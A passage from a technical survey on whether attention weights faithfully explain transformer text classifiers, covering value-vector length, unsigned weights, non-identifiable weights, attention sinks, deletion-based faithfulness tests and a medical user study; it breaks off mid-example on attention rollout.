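Here $x_j$ is token j's vector as it enters the layer, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its attention weight. The expression in brackets is the value vector, and $W^O$ is this head's part of the matrix that the layer applies to the joined head outputs. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of each term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight alone.

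They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the base version of BERT. In an average head, the standard deviation of the length of f(x) was 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so a token could add thirteen times as much as another with the same weight. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and vector length. The correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. (Without punctuation and special tokens, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.) BERT evidently reduces the contribution of common words mainly by shortening their vectors, so a map of raw attention can easily overstate the contribution of words like "the".

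Vector length is still an incomplete measure of a word's effect on the label. In the example above, suppose the value vectors are (0.1, 4), (0.5, 0) and (−6, 1), and the output layer uses only the first coordinate. The pushes are the same as in the table, but the weighted lengths are 2.66, 0.12 and 0.55. A map based on length would still rank "the" first, because most of the length of its value vector comes from the second coordinate, which the output layer ignores. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much a token adds to a head's output, and the rest of the network may use only a little of that.

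### A weight has no minus sign

The softmax function produces only positive numbers, so a heat map of attention weights cannot show that a word counts against the predicted class. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The classifier predicts "negative", and raw attention gives both phrases positive scores, although "good service" must have made that prediction less likely.

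Their test takes the token $x^*$ with the largest score, ignoring the sign, and removes it. The change in the probability of the predicted class $\hat y$ is

$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

where f is the classifier. If the token had a positive score, the probability should fall without it, which makes ΔC positive. If the probability rises instead, the explanation has the direction wrong, and Liu and colleagues count a violation. They removed tokens in three ways, because a mutilated input can itself disturb a classifier: they deleted the token, set its attention weight to zero, or replaced it with a neutral mask. They then averaged the results.

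Liu and colleagues ran experiments on nine datasets. On the text datasets, they tested LSTMs and convolutional networks with an attention layer on top. On two datasets of questions about images, they tested two transformers and two simpler attention models. The table gives the average share of violations.

| Explanation | LSTMs, convolutional networks and other simple attention models | Transformers (image questions only) |
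|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

For the transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores. Multiplying it by the length of the vector helped little, since lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. But Liu and colleagues tested no transformer on text classification, and the task may account for some of the gap between the columns, since raw attention also had a violation rate of about 40% in one of the simpler models for image questions. The test also ignores the size of an effect, so a token whose removal raises the probability from 0.950 to 0.951 counts as a violation just as much as one whose removal reverses the decision.

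A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues separates two faults of raw attention, which can rank the wrong token first and gives its scores no sign. Multiplying each weight by the absolute value of its gradient can change the top token but leaves every score positive. Multiplying by only the gradient's sign keeps the top token and corrects its direction. On Yelp reviews, violations fell from 31% with raw attention to 15% with the absolute value, 16% with the sign and 2% with the full gradient. On AG News, they fell from 28% to 7%, 18% and 3% respectively. The missing sign is therefore only part of the problem, and on AG News picking a different token helped more than adding a sign to the old one.

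The usual deletion tests can miss a heavily weighted token that counts against the prediction. In some of the models that answer questions about images, raw attention had a violation rate of about 40% but did at least as well on sufficiency as attention multiplied by gradients. Sufficiency averages over large groups of tokens, so one counterproductive token at the top has little effect on the score. That token can still mislead someone reading a heat map, who is likely to look at the darkest word first.

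### What happens after the weighted average

Even an accurate, signed score for each term in the head's output would describe only one step. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, give the standard form of the steps that follow. With x for the vector at one position, they are

$$x'=\text{LayerNorm}(x+\text{Attention}(x)),\qquad x''=\text{LayerNorm}(x'+\text{FFN}(x'))$$

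$$\text{FFN}(x)=\phi(xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, FFN is the feed-forward network, and φ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

The x in the first sum is the position's old vector, which the residual connection adds without any attention weight. If the old vector has a length of 10 and the attention output has a length of 1, even a perfect account of the attention output explains only a small part of the new vector. The heat map would look the same if the two lengths were swapped.

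The feed-forward network then makes it harder to give each word separate credit. Suppose one of its units outputs max(0, s − 1), and "not" and "good" each add 0.8 to s. Together they produce 0.6, but either word alone produces 0. The attention weights on the two words would not show that the unit's output depends on having both.

By the last layer these steps have happened many times, and the vector at "dull" contains a lot of information from the other words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, estimated how much of the vector at each position still came from that position's own token. They calculated how strongly each vector inside BERT responded to small changes in every input token, then expressed each token's effect as a share of the total. Across 408 texts averaging 58 tokens, the median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first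 layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last.

The original word still stands out, since an even split among 58 tokens would give each one 1.7%. It was the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions in the last two layers. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original word from the final vector, and it picked the right token from those in the same text 93% of the time. A vector can evidently be recognisable as "dull" even though most of what affects it comes from other tokens.

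These shares are based on gradients, which are only a proxy for the amount of information. The decline from layer to layer is more informative than the exact percentages, and is a reason to distrust last-layer maps in particular.

### Different weights, identical output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's output does not always determine its attention weights. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional value vectors 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an average of 2, and so do the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The middle token has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second, but everything after the head receives the same number.

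For longer vectors, put each token's f(x) in a row of a matrix T, leaving out the constant terms. If a is the row of attention weights for one position, the head's output is aT. Changing the weights by ã leaves the output alone and keeps the total at 1 if

$$\tilde a\,T=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j \tilde a_j=0.$$

T has n rows, one for each token in the text, but its rank is at most $d_v$, the length of a value vector in one head. The weights can therefore move in at least $n-d_v-1$ independent directions without changing the head's output or their sum of 1. In the base version of BERT, $d_v$ is 64, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 such directions. The new weights must also be positive. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

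Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights allowed the prediction to change by up to 0.01, whereas in this proof it doesn't change at all. But the proof needs at least 66 tokens in BERT's case, so it applies to a typical IMDB review but not a typical SST sentence. It also guarantees only that different weights exist, and their heat map may look much like the original. If nearly all the weight is on one token, the weights may barely be able to change.

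Another objection, similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's about swapped weights, is that the proof ignores how a head generates its weights. The head computes them from queries and keys, so if the keys have few dimensions, many combinations of scores are impossible. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raised this objection and found that whether the output determines the weights depends heavily on how many dimensions the keys have. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) still treats non-unique weights as a real problem for relatively long inputs.

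Part of a row of weights in an attention heat map may have no effect on the model's output. Brunner and colleagues subtracted that part and called the remainder effective attention. On Wikipedia text, BERT's raw attention has a large peak in the middle layers at [SEP], a token that BERT's input format places at the end of each text. The peak disappeared in the effective attention. Effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so it may have its own problems as a replacement for the weights.

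### Why heads attend to separators and first tokens

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured where BERT's attention concentrates, using 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens, each with two [SEP] tokens. If attention were spread evenly, the two [SEP] tokens together would receive about 1/64 of it, but in layers 6 to 10 they received more than half. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS], and those in the last layers to full stops and commas.

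Clark and colleagues found that when heads update the vector at [SEP], they give over 90% of their attention to the two [SEP] tokens. If [SEP] collected a summary of the text for other heads to read, heads should attend broadly when they update its vector. Another clue comes from a head in layer 8 in which the object of a verb attends to its verb, with an accuracy of 86.8%. This function doesn't apply to words that are not nouns, and in that head they mostly attend to [SEP].

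Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", meaning that it has little effect and occurs when a head's function doesn't apply. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to that function. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to [SEP] were very small, so slightly more or less of it would hardly have changed BERT's output.

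A token with a large attention weight can contribute little if its vector is short. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between BERT's attention weight on [SEP] and the length of [SEP]'s vector, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Where the weight on [SEP] is large, the vector tends to be short, which largely cancels the effect of the weight.

This changes the meaning of all the other weights in the row. If $\alpha_0$ is the weight on such a token and its vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

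$$(1-\alpha_0)\sum_{j\ge 1}\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_0}\,v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of token j. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the factor $1-\alpha_0$ as a gate on the head. Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9, "dull" 0.06 and "film" 0.04. Someone who drops [SEP] from the heat map and rescales the rest will see 0.6 and 0.4. A head that gives [SEP] no weight and the two words 0.6 and 0.4 produces exactly the same map, although its output is ten times as large. Leaving special tokens out makes a heat map tidier, but it also removes the sign that a head was almost switched off.

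Clark and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning, the stage when it is trained on a labelled task. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of BERT research, reports that [SEP] and [CLS] both still receive a lot of attention after fine-tuning, in proportions that depend on the task. Clark and colleagues found that attention from [CLS] in the last layer of the untuned model was spread widely, with an entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even split among about 49 tokens. A heat map of that attention would be nearly flat, so any strong pattern that appears after fine-tuning must come from training on the labels.

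### Sinks in larger models

Researchers now call these tokens attention sinks. Su and colleagues, who reviewed more than 200 studies of them, define a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little, so a large weight alone doesn't make a token a sink. In decoders the sink is usually the first token, which is often a marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to this marker in a typical prompt. A classifier built on such a decoder would probably produce heat maps in which the start marker outweighs everything in the text itself.

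The start marker's value vectors are short here too. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B were much shorter than the average of the other tokens. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to the start marker otherwise. Of the value vectors they plotted for that head, the start marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest.

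Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks force a model to put heavy weight on a token that contributes almost nothing. In the paper's task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger and zero everywhere else. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the output at an ordinary position can be zero only if the weight goes to tokens whose value vectors are close to zero. The content tokens can't have such vectors, because the model needs their content at the trigger, so only the start token, which has no content, can take the weight. A single-layer model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its weight on the start token, making it an attention sink, at every non-trigger position. For deeper models, the proof guarantees a sink in at least one layer at one such position.

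A sink is unnecessary if the attention weights don't have to sum to 1. Ran-Milo constructed a model with unnormalised attention that solves the same task with no weight on the start token. The proof covers only an artificial task and networks made only of attention layers, but Gu and colleagues also found no sinks when they trained language models of up to a billion parameters with a kind of unnormalised attention.

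Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also help by keeping a deep network from mixing its tokens until they all look alike. They replaced one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" with "best", and followed the change through the layers. It spread much further without the start marker. Their account also predicts stronger sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 rose from 46% in the 8B model to 78% in the 405B model.

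A token that adds almost nothing to a head's output can still be essential to the model. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always first. When they then left it out, the sink vanished and the loss (a measure of error) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Without the marker, its weight has to go to other tokens, whose vectors are not small. Deleting a sink could therefore make it look like the most important token, even though it carries no information about the content.

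Some researchers dispute that sinks are inert. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that every token that attends to the sink receives its vector as a tag, which later layers use to tell those tokens from the rest. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that, in models that process images and text, the sink carries structured information about the whole input. Sinks are also hard to move. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test in which the developers added a separate learned sink to their model, but the first token still attracted much of the attention in several heads. In BERT, the small gradients and short vectors make the no-op explanation more likely for most attention to [SEP]. In another model, someone would have to measure the sink's vectors before concluding that attention to it contributes little.

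### Looking at a head across many texts

Even without a sink, it can be hard to tell why a head attends to a particular word. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic released HeadVis, a tool for studying this. In the paper *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tried it on heads from Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool shows where a head attends across a large and varied collection of texts. It also breaks down the score between two tokens into features, which are patterns in the model's internal vectors that correspond to recognisable content, such as "a place in Zambia".

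In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in the phrase "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of "a". The later head was responding to a country that didn't fit the rest of the text. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used the other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27. The weight was meaningful, even though it would look like noise on a heat map because the word "a" itself was irrelevant.

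Earlier research had linked another head to measuring the length of a line, but it turned out to have three unrelated behaviours. It connects line breaks, joins the pieces of long words such as "interpret" and "ability", and links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. When linking the tokens of a year, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986, which Luger and colleagues found by trying one year after another in the same prompt.

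Luger and colleagues describe four obstacles to interpreting attention in general. Researchers don't yet know what the basic units of attention look like, so they study heads instead. One head may combine several behaviours. A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads, although Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model. Finally, even a head with only one behaviour may compare tokens in so many dimensions that nobody can describe it simply.

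Anthropic published the tool's interface as open-source code, with a demo that covers some of Haiku 3.5's heads and every head in the small open model Gemma 3 1B. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced in June that their site offered the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. But the original study's examples are four selected heads from one decoder, so they can't show how common each problem is in fine-tuned classifiers.

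The most relevant finding for classifiers is that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour in general. Earlier work had identified one head as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. But none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question, and its broader role seems to be finding earlier content that the model is about to repeat. A classifier's test set is similarly narrow. If a head attends to complaints in a thousand restaurant reviews, "complaint head" may be a fair summary of its behaviour on those reviews, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the head will do on a different kind of text.

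## How do raw attention weights perform on transformer classifiers?

Short value vectors, missing signs and attention sinks are reasons to expect raw attention to explain a transformer classifier badly. Researchers have measured how well it explains fine-tuned BERT and similar models, and whether gradients do better on the same classifiers. The results depend heavily on the test.

### Agreement with newer methods

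Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison in *Order in the Court*, adding a transformer and newer explanation methods. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two sets of film reviews and three tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They then ranked the tokens of 500 test texts per dataset by attention and by five other methods: LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a neutral input), and two fast approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP.

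| Average Kendall's τ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and the other methods | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| The other methods and one another | 0.35 | 0.09 |

In the BiLSTM, the other methods agreed with attention less than they agreed among themselves, as Jain and Wallace also found. In DistilBERT, they agreed with attention slightly more than among themselves, but a τ of 0.09 means that they ordered only 55% of word pairs the same way. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are supposed to estimate the same quantity, but on short film reviews their τ with each other was 0.81 for the BiLSTM and 0.04 for DistilBERT.

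In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a longer version of the work, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by rank correlation. A low τ with gradients doesn't count against attention in particular. If only one ranking of the words is correct, at most one of these methods can be right about DistilBERT, and nobody knows which. If several rankings are equally valid, the methods can disagree without any of them being wrong.

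They also show a sentence for which the average τ was 0.01, although nearly all the heat maps emphasised the word "technically". If two methods agree on the most important word of a ten-word sentence but order the other nine at random, τ is only 0.2 on average, and for a 200-word review it is 0.01. Since most people look only at the darkest words, τ can be close to zero for two maps that they would interpret the same way.

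The objection is convincing for transformers but weaker for the BiLSTM, where the other methods agreed with one another and attention still differed from them. For DistilBERT, Neely and colleagues used attention rollout instead of raw attention. Rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers together, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. The 0.16 is therefore not a score for raw attention. The case against rank correlation still holds, because it depends on how little the other methods agreed with one another.

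Neely and colleagues instead recommend checking whether explanations fit human intuition for the task. This measures plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of faithfulness tests. Deletion tests at least measure how the classifier's output changes when tokens are removed.

### Deleting the top-attended tokens

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, removed tokens in order of importance until the classifier changed its label. Their attention score for a token was the attention weight from [CLS] to that token in the last layer, averaged over heads. They used BERT for film reviews (SST), news (AG News) and tweets (SemEval). For Evidence Inference they used a version of BERT trained on scientific text, and for the reading-comprehension dataset MultiRC they used RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. The table gives the average fraction of tokens they had to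 remove, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Random | Raw attention | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| AG News | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| MultiRC | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| SemEval | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Raw attention beat random order on every dataset, and it beat both gradient methods on every dataset except MultiRC, where it tied with one of them. These results are much better than the theory would suggest but still not good in absolute terms, since more than half of an SST sentence had to be removed before the label changed.

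Attention weights did less well a year later in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, by the same researchers (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022). They fine-tuned BERT on six sets of reviews and measured comprehensiveness, averaged over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They divided each score by the loss of confidence when the whole text is blank, so a score of 1 would mean that removing the highlighted tokens lowers confidence as much as removing the whole text.

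| Dataset | Random | Raw attention | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| IMDB | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Yelp | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Amazon, digital music | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Amazon, pantry | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Amazon, musical instruments | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Here raw attention is clearly better than random scores on only two of the six datasets, the same two on which it beats the gradient methods. On SST, the methods rank in the opposite order from the year before, even though the type of classifier is the same. The most likely reason is that the tests measure different things. One counts deletions until the label changes, while the other averages the loss of confidence at fixed cut-offs, and a classifier can lose confidence long before its label changes.

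Changing the pre-trained model can also reverse the ranking of raw attention and gradient-based methods. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on newsgroup posts with 20 topics and replaced the highlighted words with padding. On BERT, raw attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.44, well above integrated gradients (0.22) and gradient × input (0.27). On RoBERTa, it had 0.20, slightly below both. The samples were small (89 and 78 posts), and the comparison has no random baseline.

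Two slower methods did far better on both models. Shapley values scored 0.89 on BERT and 0.84 on RoBERTa, and LIME scored 0.69 and 0.57. Lu and Ma also asked GPT-4 to pick the influential words, giving it only the text and the predicted topic. Its choices scored 0.58 and 0.57, so they mattered more to the classifiers than the words with the highest attention weights. In a task like this, where a few words reveal the topic, a good guess at those words may be enough to do well in a deletion test.

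LIME and Shapley values lead partly because of how the test works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) makes this point about LIME, which came first on both deletion measures in that paper. LIME learns its scores from altered copies of the text and is then tested on similar copies. Attention has no such advantage but still came second on comprehensiveness, with 0.28 against 0.04 for random scores.

### Texts with holes in them

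A weakness of all these scores is that a classifier's confidence may fall simply because a text with missing words is unlike its training data. *Learning to Explain* (2026) gives this as one of several reasons to prefer comparison with human rationales, though that comparison again measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Attention can score worse than random deletion. When Chrysostomou and Aletras tested a BERT model trained on musical instrument reviews on reviews of pantry products, deleting random tokens gave a comprehensiveness of 0.27, while deleting the top-attended tokens gave only 0.22. Scores often rose on unfamiliar kinds of text. When a model trained on SST classified IMDB reviews, attention's score rose from 0.22 to 0.34, but the random score also rose, from 0.19 to 0.23. Chrysostomou and Aletras consider such increases misleading and recommend trusting a method on new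 kinds of text only if it beats random scores. The same rule would be sensible on familiar text, because attention's 0.26 on musical instruments looks better than its 0.22 on SST but does not beat the random score.

A more thorough remedy is to retrain the classifier on the masked texts. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, start from a method that masks the top 10% of tokens by importance across the whole dataset, trains a new model on the rest, and checks whether it does worse than a model trained with random masking. However, in "The movie is great. I really liked it.", masking "great" leaves "liked", and the new model can learn the label from that word even if the explanation of the first model was faithful. Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the importance scores after each round. A faithful method should then pick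 "liked", which is masked in the next round.

They found that no method was consistently the most faithful, and that the ranking depended on the model and the task. But they tested attention only in a BiLSTM. For RoBERTa they tested gradients instead, because there is no single way to reduce its many attention heads to one score per token. Retraining also shows only whether the masked tokens contained information that a model could learn to use, which is not quite the same as whether the original classifier used them.

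*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) turned retraining into a way of building classifiers. A first BERT model scores the tokens, for example by attention from [CLS] in the second-to-last layer. A simple rule keeps the highest-scoring tokens, and a second BERT model learns the task from those alone. Chrysostomou and Aletras applied this method to raw attention. With the top 20% of each AG News text, the second model reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.93 for a model trained on full texts. With 10% of each Evidence Inference text, it matched the full-text score of 0.82. It scored lower than the full-text model on SST (0.83 compared with 0.91) and SemEval (0.48 compared with 0.58).

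Attention evidently finds informative words in some datasets. The selected words are also a faithful explanation of the second model in one sense, because that model received no other input. They don't necessarily explain the first model, and Jain and colleagues say explicitly that the scores used to select them don't have to be faithful. This is an attractive way to avoid the problem for someone who can replace the classifier, but it doesn't help explain decisions that an existing classifier has already made.

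The most practical remedy may be to include masked texts when fine-tuning the classifier, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) does. Because the classifier has then seen masked texts in training, a tester can mask the top tokens, recompute the scores and mask again without training anything new. A separate check flags any masked text that still looks unlike the training data. This remedy also requires control over how the classifier is trained.

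Ordinary deletion measures remain the usual choice for existing classifiers, and some evidence supports them. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) found that two of these measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, were better than the other measures it compared at scoring relatively faithful explanations above random ones. But that is an easy test, and the disagreements over raw attention are mostly about finer differences.

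### Changing the weights themselves

Changing the attention weights while leaving the text intact is a more direct test of whether they matter than deleting parts of the text. Neely and colleagues compared DistilBERT with a version in which all attention weights were equal. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.779 to 0.599 on MNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and from 0.888 to 0.832 on the Quora questions. It hardly fell on film reviews, from 0.842 to 0.823 for single sentences and from 0.890 to 0.879 for whole reviews.

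How much a transformer depends on its attention weights varies with the task, much as it does in recurrent networks. Classifiers that have to match two texts clearly use learned attention. For sentiment, the task in most heat-map examples, DistilBERT barely needs it, which casts the same doubt on its heat maps as on those of the LSTM news classifiers.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, published in July 2026, reports a subtler intervention in text generators. The researchers wanted to know whether prepositions, articles and punctuation marks help a model keep track of earlier text because they receive attention. They added a constant δ to the attention score of every such token j, in every head and layer:

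$$A'(q,j)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}+B(j)\right)[q,j],\qquad B(j)=\begin{cases}\delta & \text{if } j \text{ is a function token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With δ = 2, the exponential of each favoured score becomes 7.4 times as large. The weights grew much less, because they must sum to 1 and raising several scores at once limits how much each weight can grow. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight on a function token rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in Llama 3.2 1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. The 16–24% increase in attention mass that the paper reports is relative to these small initial weights, not a share of all attention.

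Performance mostly did not improve. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. Llama 3.2 3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points, though with only two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90, so its overall change was roughly zero. The researchers conclude that average attention reflects a computation rather than causing it, and that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors.

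Their other main argument is less convincing. They gave the models four facts about people with invented names and tested whether they ranked the right name first. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Llama 3.2 1B in 58.5%. The researchers regard this as the opposite of what should follow from the decline of attention with distance. But attention declined less in OPT (82%) than in Llama (90%), so the model that kept more of its attention also succeeded more often, as one would expect if attention mattered.

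The intervention is better evidence, but it applies to classifiers only loosely. The models were generators with at most 3.2 billion parameters and no fine-tuning, and the researchers confirmed the change in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern longer distances. They also raised the weights on a whole class of tokens in all heads at once. A classifier's heat map implies something narrower, such as that the weight from [CLS] to "dull" helped produce "negative". Lowering just that weight would test this, and a null result for commas and prepositions in GPT-2 doesn't predict the outcome. The intervention does suggest that, in classifiers too, a map that averages over heads may show a real change in attention without any change in what the model does.

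### Heat maps in front of medical experts

An explanation that fails a faithfulness test might still help people do their work. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* with five medical experts, who each sorted 200 research articles by study type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. The experts worked in Epistemonikos, a database that physicians use to find medical evidence. The classifier was XLNet, a transformer of about the same generation as BERT. The researchers fine-tuned it on almost 400,000 documents, reaching an average F1 of 0.97, and averaged the attention weights from its last layer over heads.

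The experts saw the abstract in one of four forms: as plain text, with a darker background behind words with more attention, with darker lettering for those words, or with bars under the words that were longer for higher attention weights. After each article, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the classifier's probability had been.

Ratings for the highlighted words peaked at around 3, while the probability scored above 4 on average for every type of article. The form of display clearly affected the ratings. For systematic reviews, background colour averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. For randomised trials, darker lettering averaged 2.34 and bars 1.62. The low ratings for bars surprised Carvallo and colleagues, because people can usually compare lengths more accurately than shades. In a standard workload questionnaire, background colour scored lowest for mental demand,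 at 37 out of 100 compared with 46 for plain text. However, the experts were least frustrated and most satisfied with their own performance when they used plain text.

The workload scores are only suggestive, because there were just five participants and their answers varied widely. The low ratings are stronger evidence, since they come from 1,000 articles. But they don't show that attention is a worse guide than other methods, because the experts never saw highlights based on gradients or a random ranking. The experts may also have had little need for an explanation, given how accurate the classifier was. The ratings also partly reflect how the weights were displayed, since the same kind of weights were rated differently when shown as bars and as background colour.

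### Why prefer attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova ask why researchers start with attention and then try to show that it is good enough, a question most of these experiments don't address. Most papers on attention as explanation aim to help developers find the words that mattered most, which is what attribution methods are for. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could just use the gradients.

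They do not endorse any particular alternative to attention, because some of these methods give unreliable results and no list of word scores can fully explain why a deep network made a prediction. They also accept that attention may suit a different user with a different goal, and cite Strout and colleagues (2019), who found that supervised attention helped people finish a task faster than ordinary or random attention did. They consider studying what attention heads do a good research aim, and object only to using the weights to measure which words mattered.

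One reply is that attention takes little computation. The simplest gradient methods add only a backward pass, but the best performers in Lu and Ma's tests need far more computation. For LIME, Neely and colleagues used 1,000 altered copies of each text in their 2022 experiments. Integrated gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, according to Madsen and colleagues, who rarely found the extra computation worthwhile. A service that has to display a map for every incoming message could therefore have good reason to avoid the more demanding methods.

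Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient takes only one backward pass, so saving computation is a poor reason to use raw attention instead. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's 2022 experiments, the product had higher comprehensiveness and sufficiency than raw attention on all six datasets. On SST, its comprehensiveness was 0.39, compared with 0.22 for raw attention. However, raw attention needed fewer deletions than the product on three of the five datasets in their 2021 paper.

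The better empirical argument against Bastings and Filippova is that the methods they prefer don't reliably outperform attention. On BERT, raw attention beat gradient × input and integrated gradients in several of the deletion tests above. A method's purpose doesn't guarantee its performance, so a developer who switched from attention to gradients on principle would sometimes get a worse explanation.

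Another defense of attention weights is that they are part of the model's own mechanism. Eggen and colleagues, who want explanations to use that mechanism, add that tests based on the output may fail to detect what attention weights capture. A translation study offers some support. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026), researchers fed the attributions of a large model into the attention of a smaller one that was learning to imitate it. Attention maps were among the two most useful kinds, and the best maps raised the smaller model's score by 20 to 30 points on a common measure of translation quality. But this test may well favor attention maps, because it feeds the attributions into another model's attention. Translation also depends on matching words between two texts, which sentiment classification doesn't.

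The reply also makes attention harder to test. If low deletion scores don't count against an attention map because it captures something other than the effect on the output, there must be another test that it could fail. Eggen and colleagues suggest randomising the weights or altering them adversarially, but leave it to others to develop such a measure. Until one exists, their argument supports using attention to study how a transformer works, but gives much less support to using a heat map to explain why a particular text got its label.

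## Can attention be corrected into a better explanation?

Several methods try to correct raw attention by adding what it leaves out: the attention in earlier layers, the effect on the label, the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. Methods that cover more of the network usually give better results, but attention makes up less of their explanations.

### Following attention back to the input

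Because the layers mix tokens, a weight in the last layer is not a weight on the word that started at that position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input. Attention rollout takes each layer's attention matrix W, averaged over heads, and averages it with the identity matrix I to allow for the residual connection. It then multiplies the results for all L layers:

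$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Suppose a network has two tokens and two layers, and the output layer takes the final vector at position 1. The attention weights are

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.6\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and averaging with the identity matrix gives

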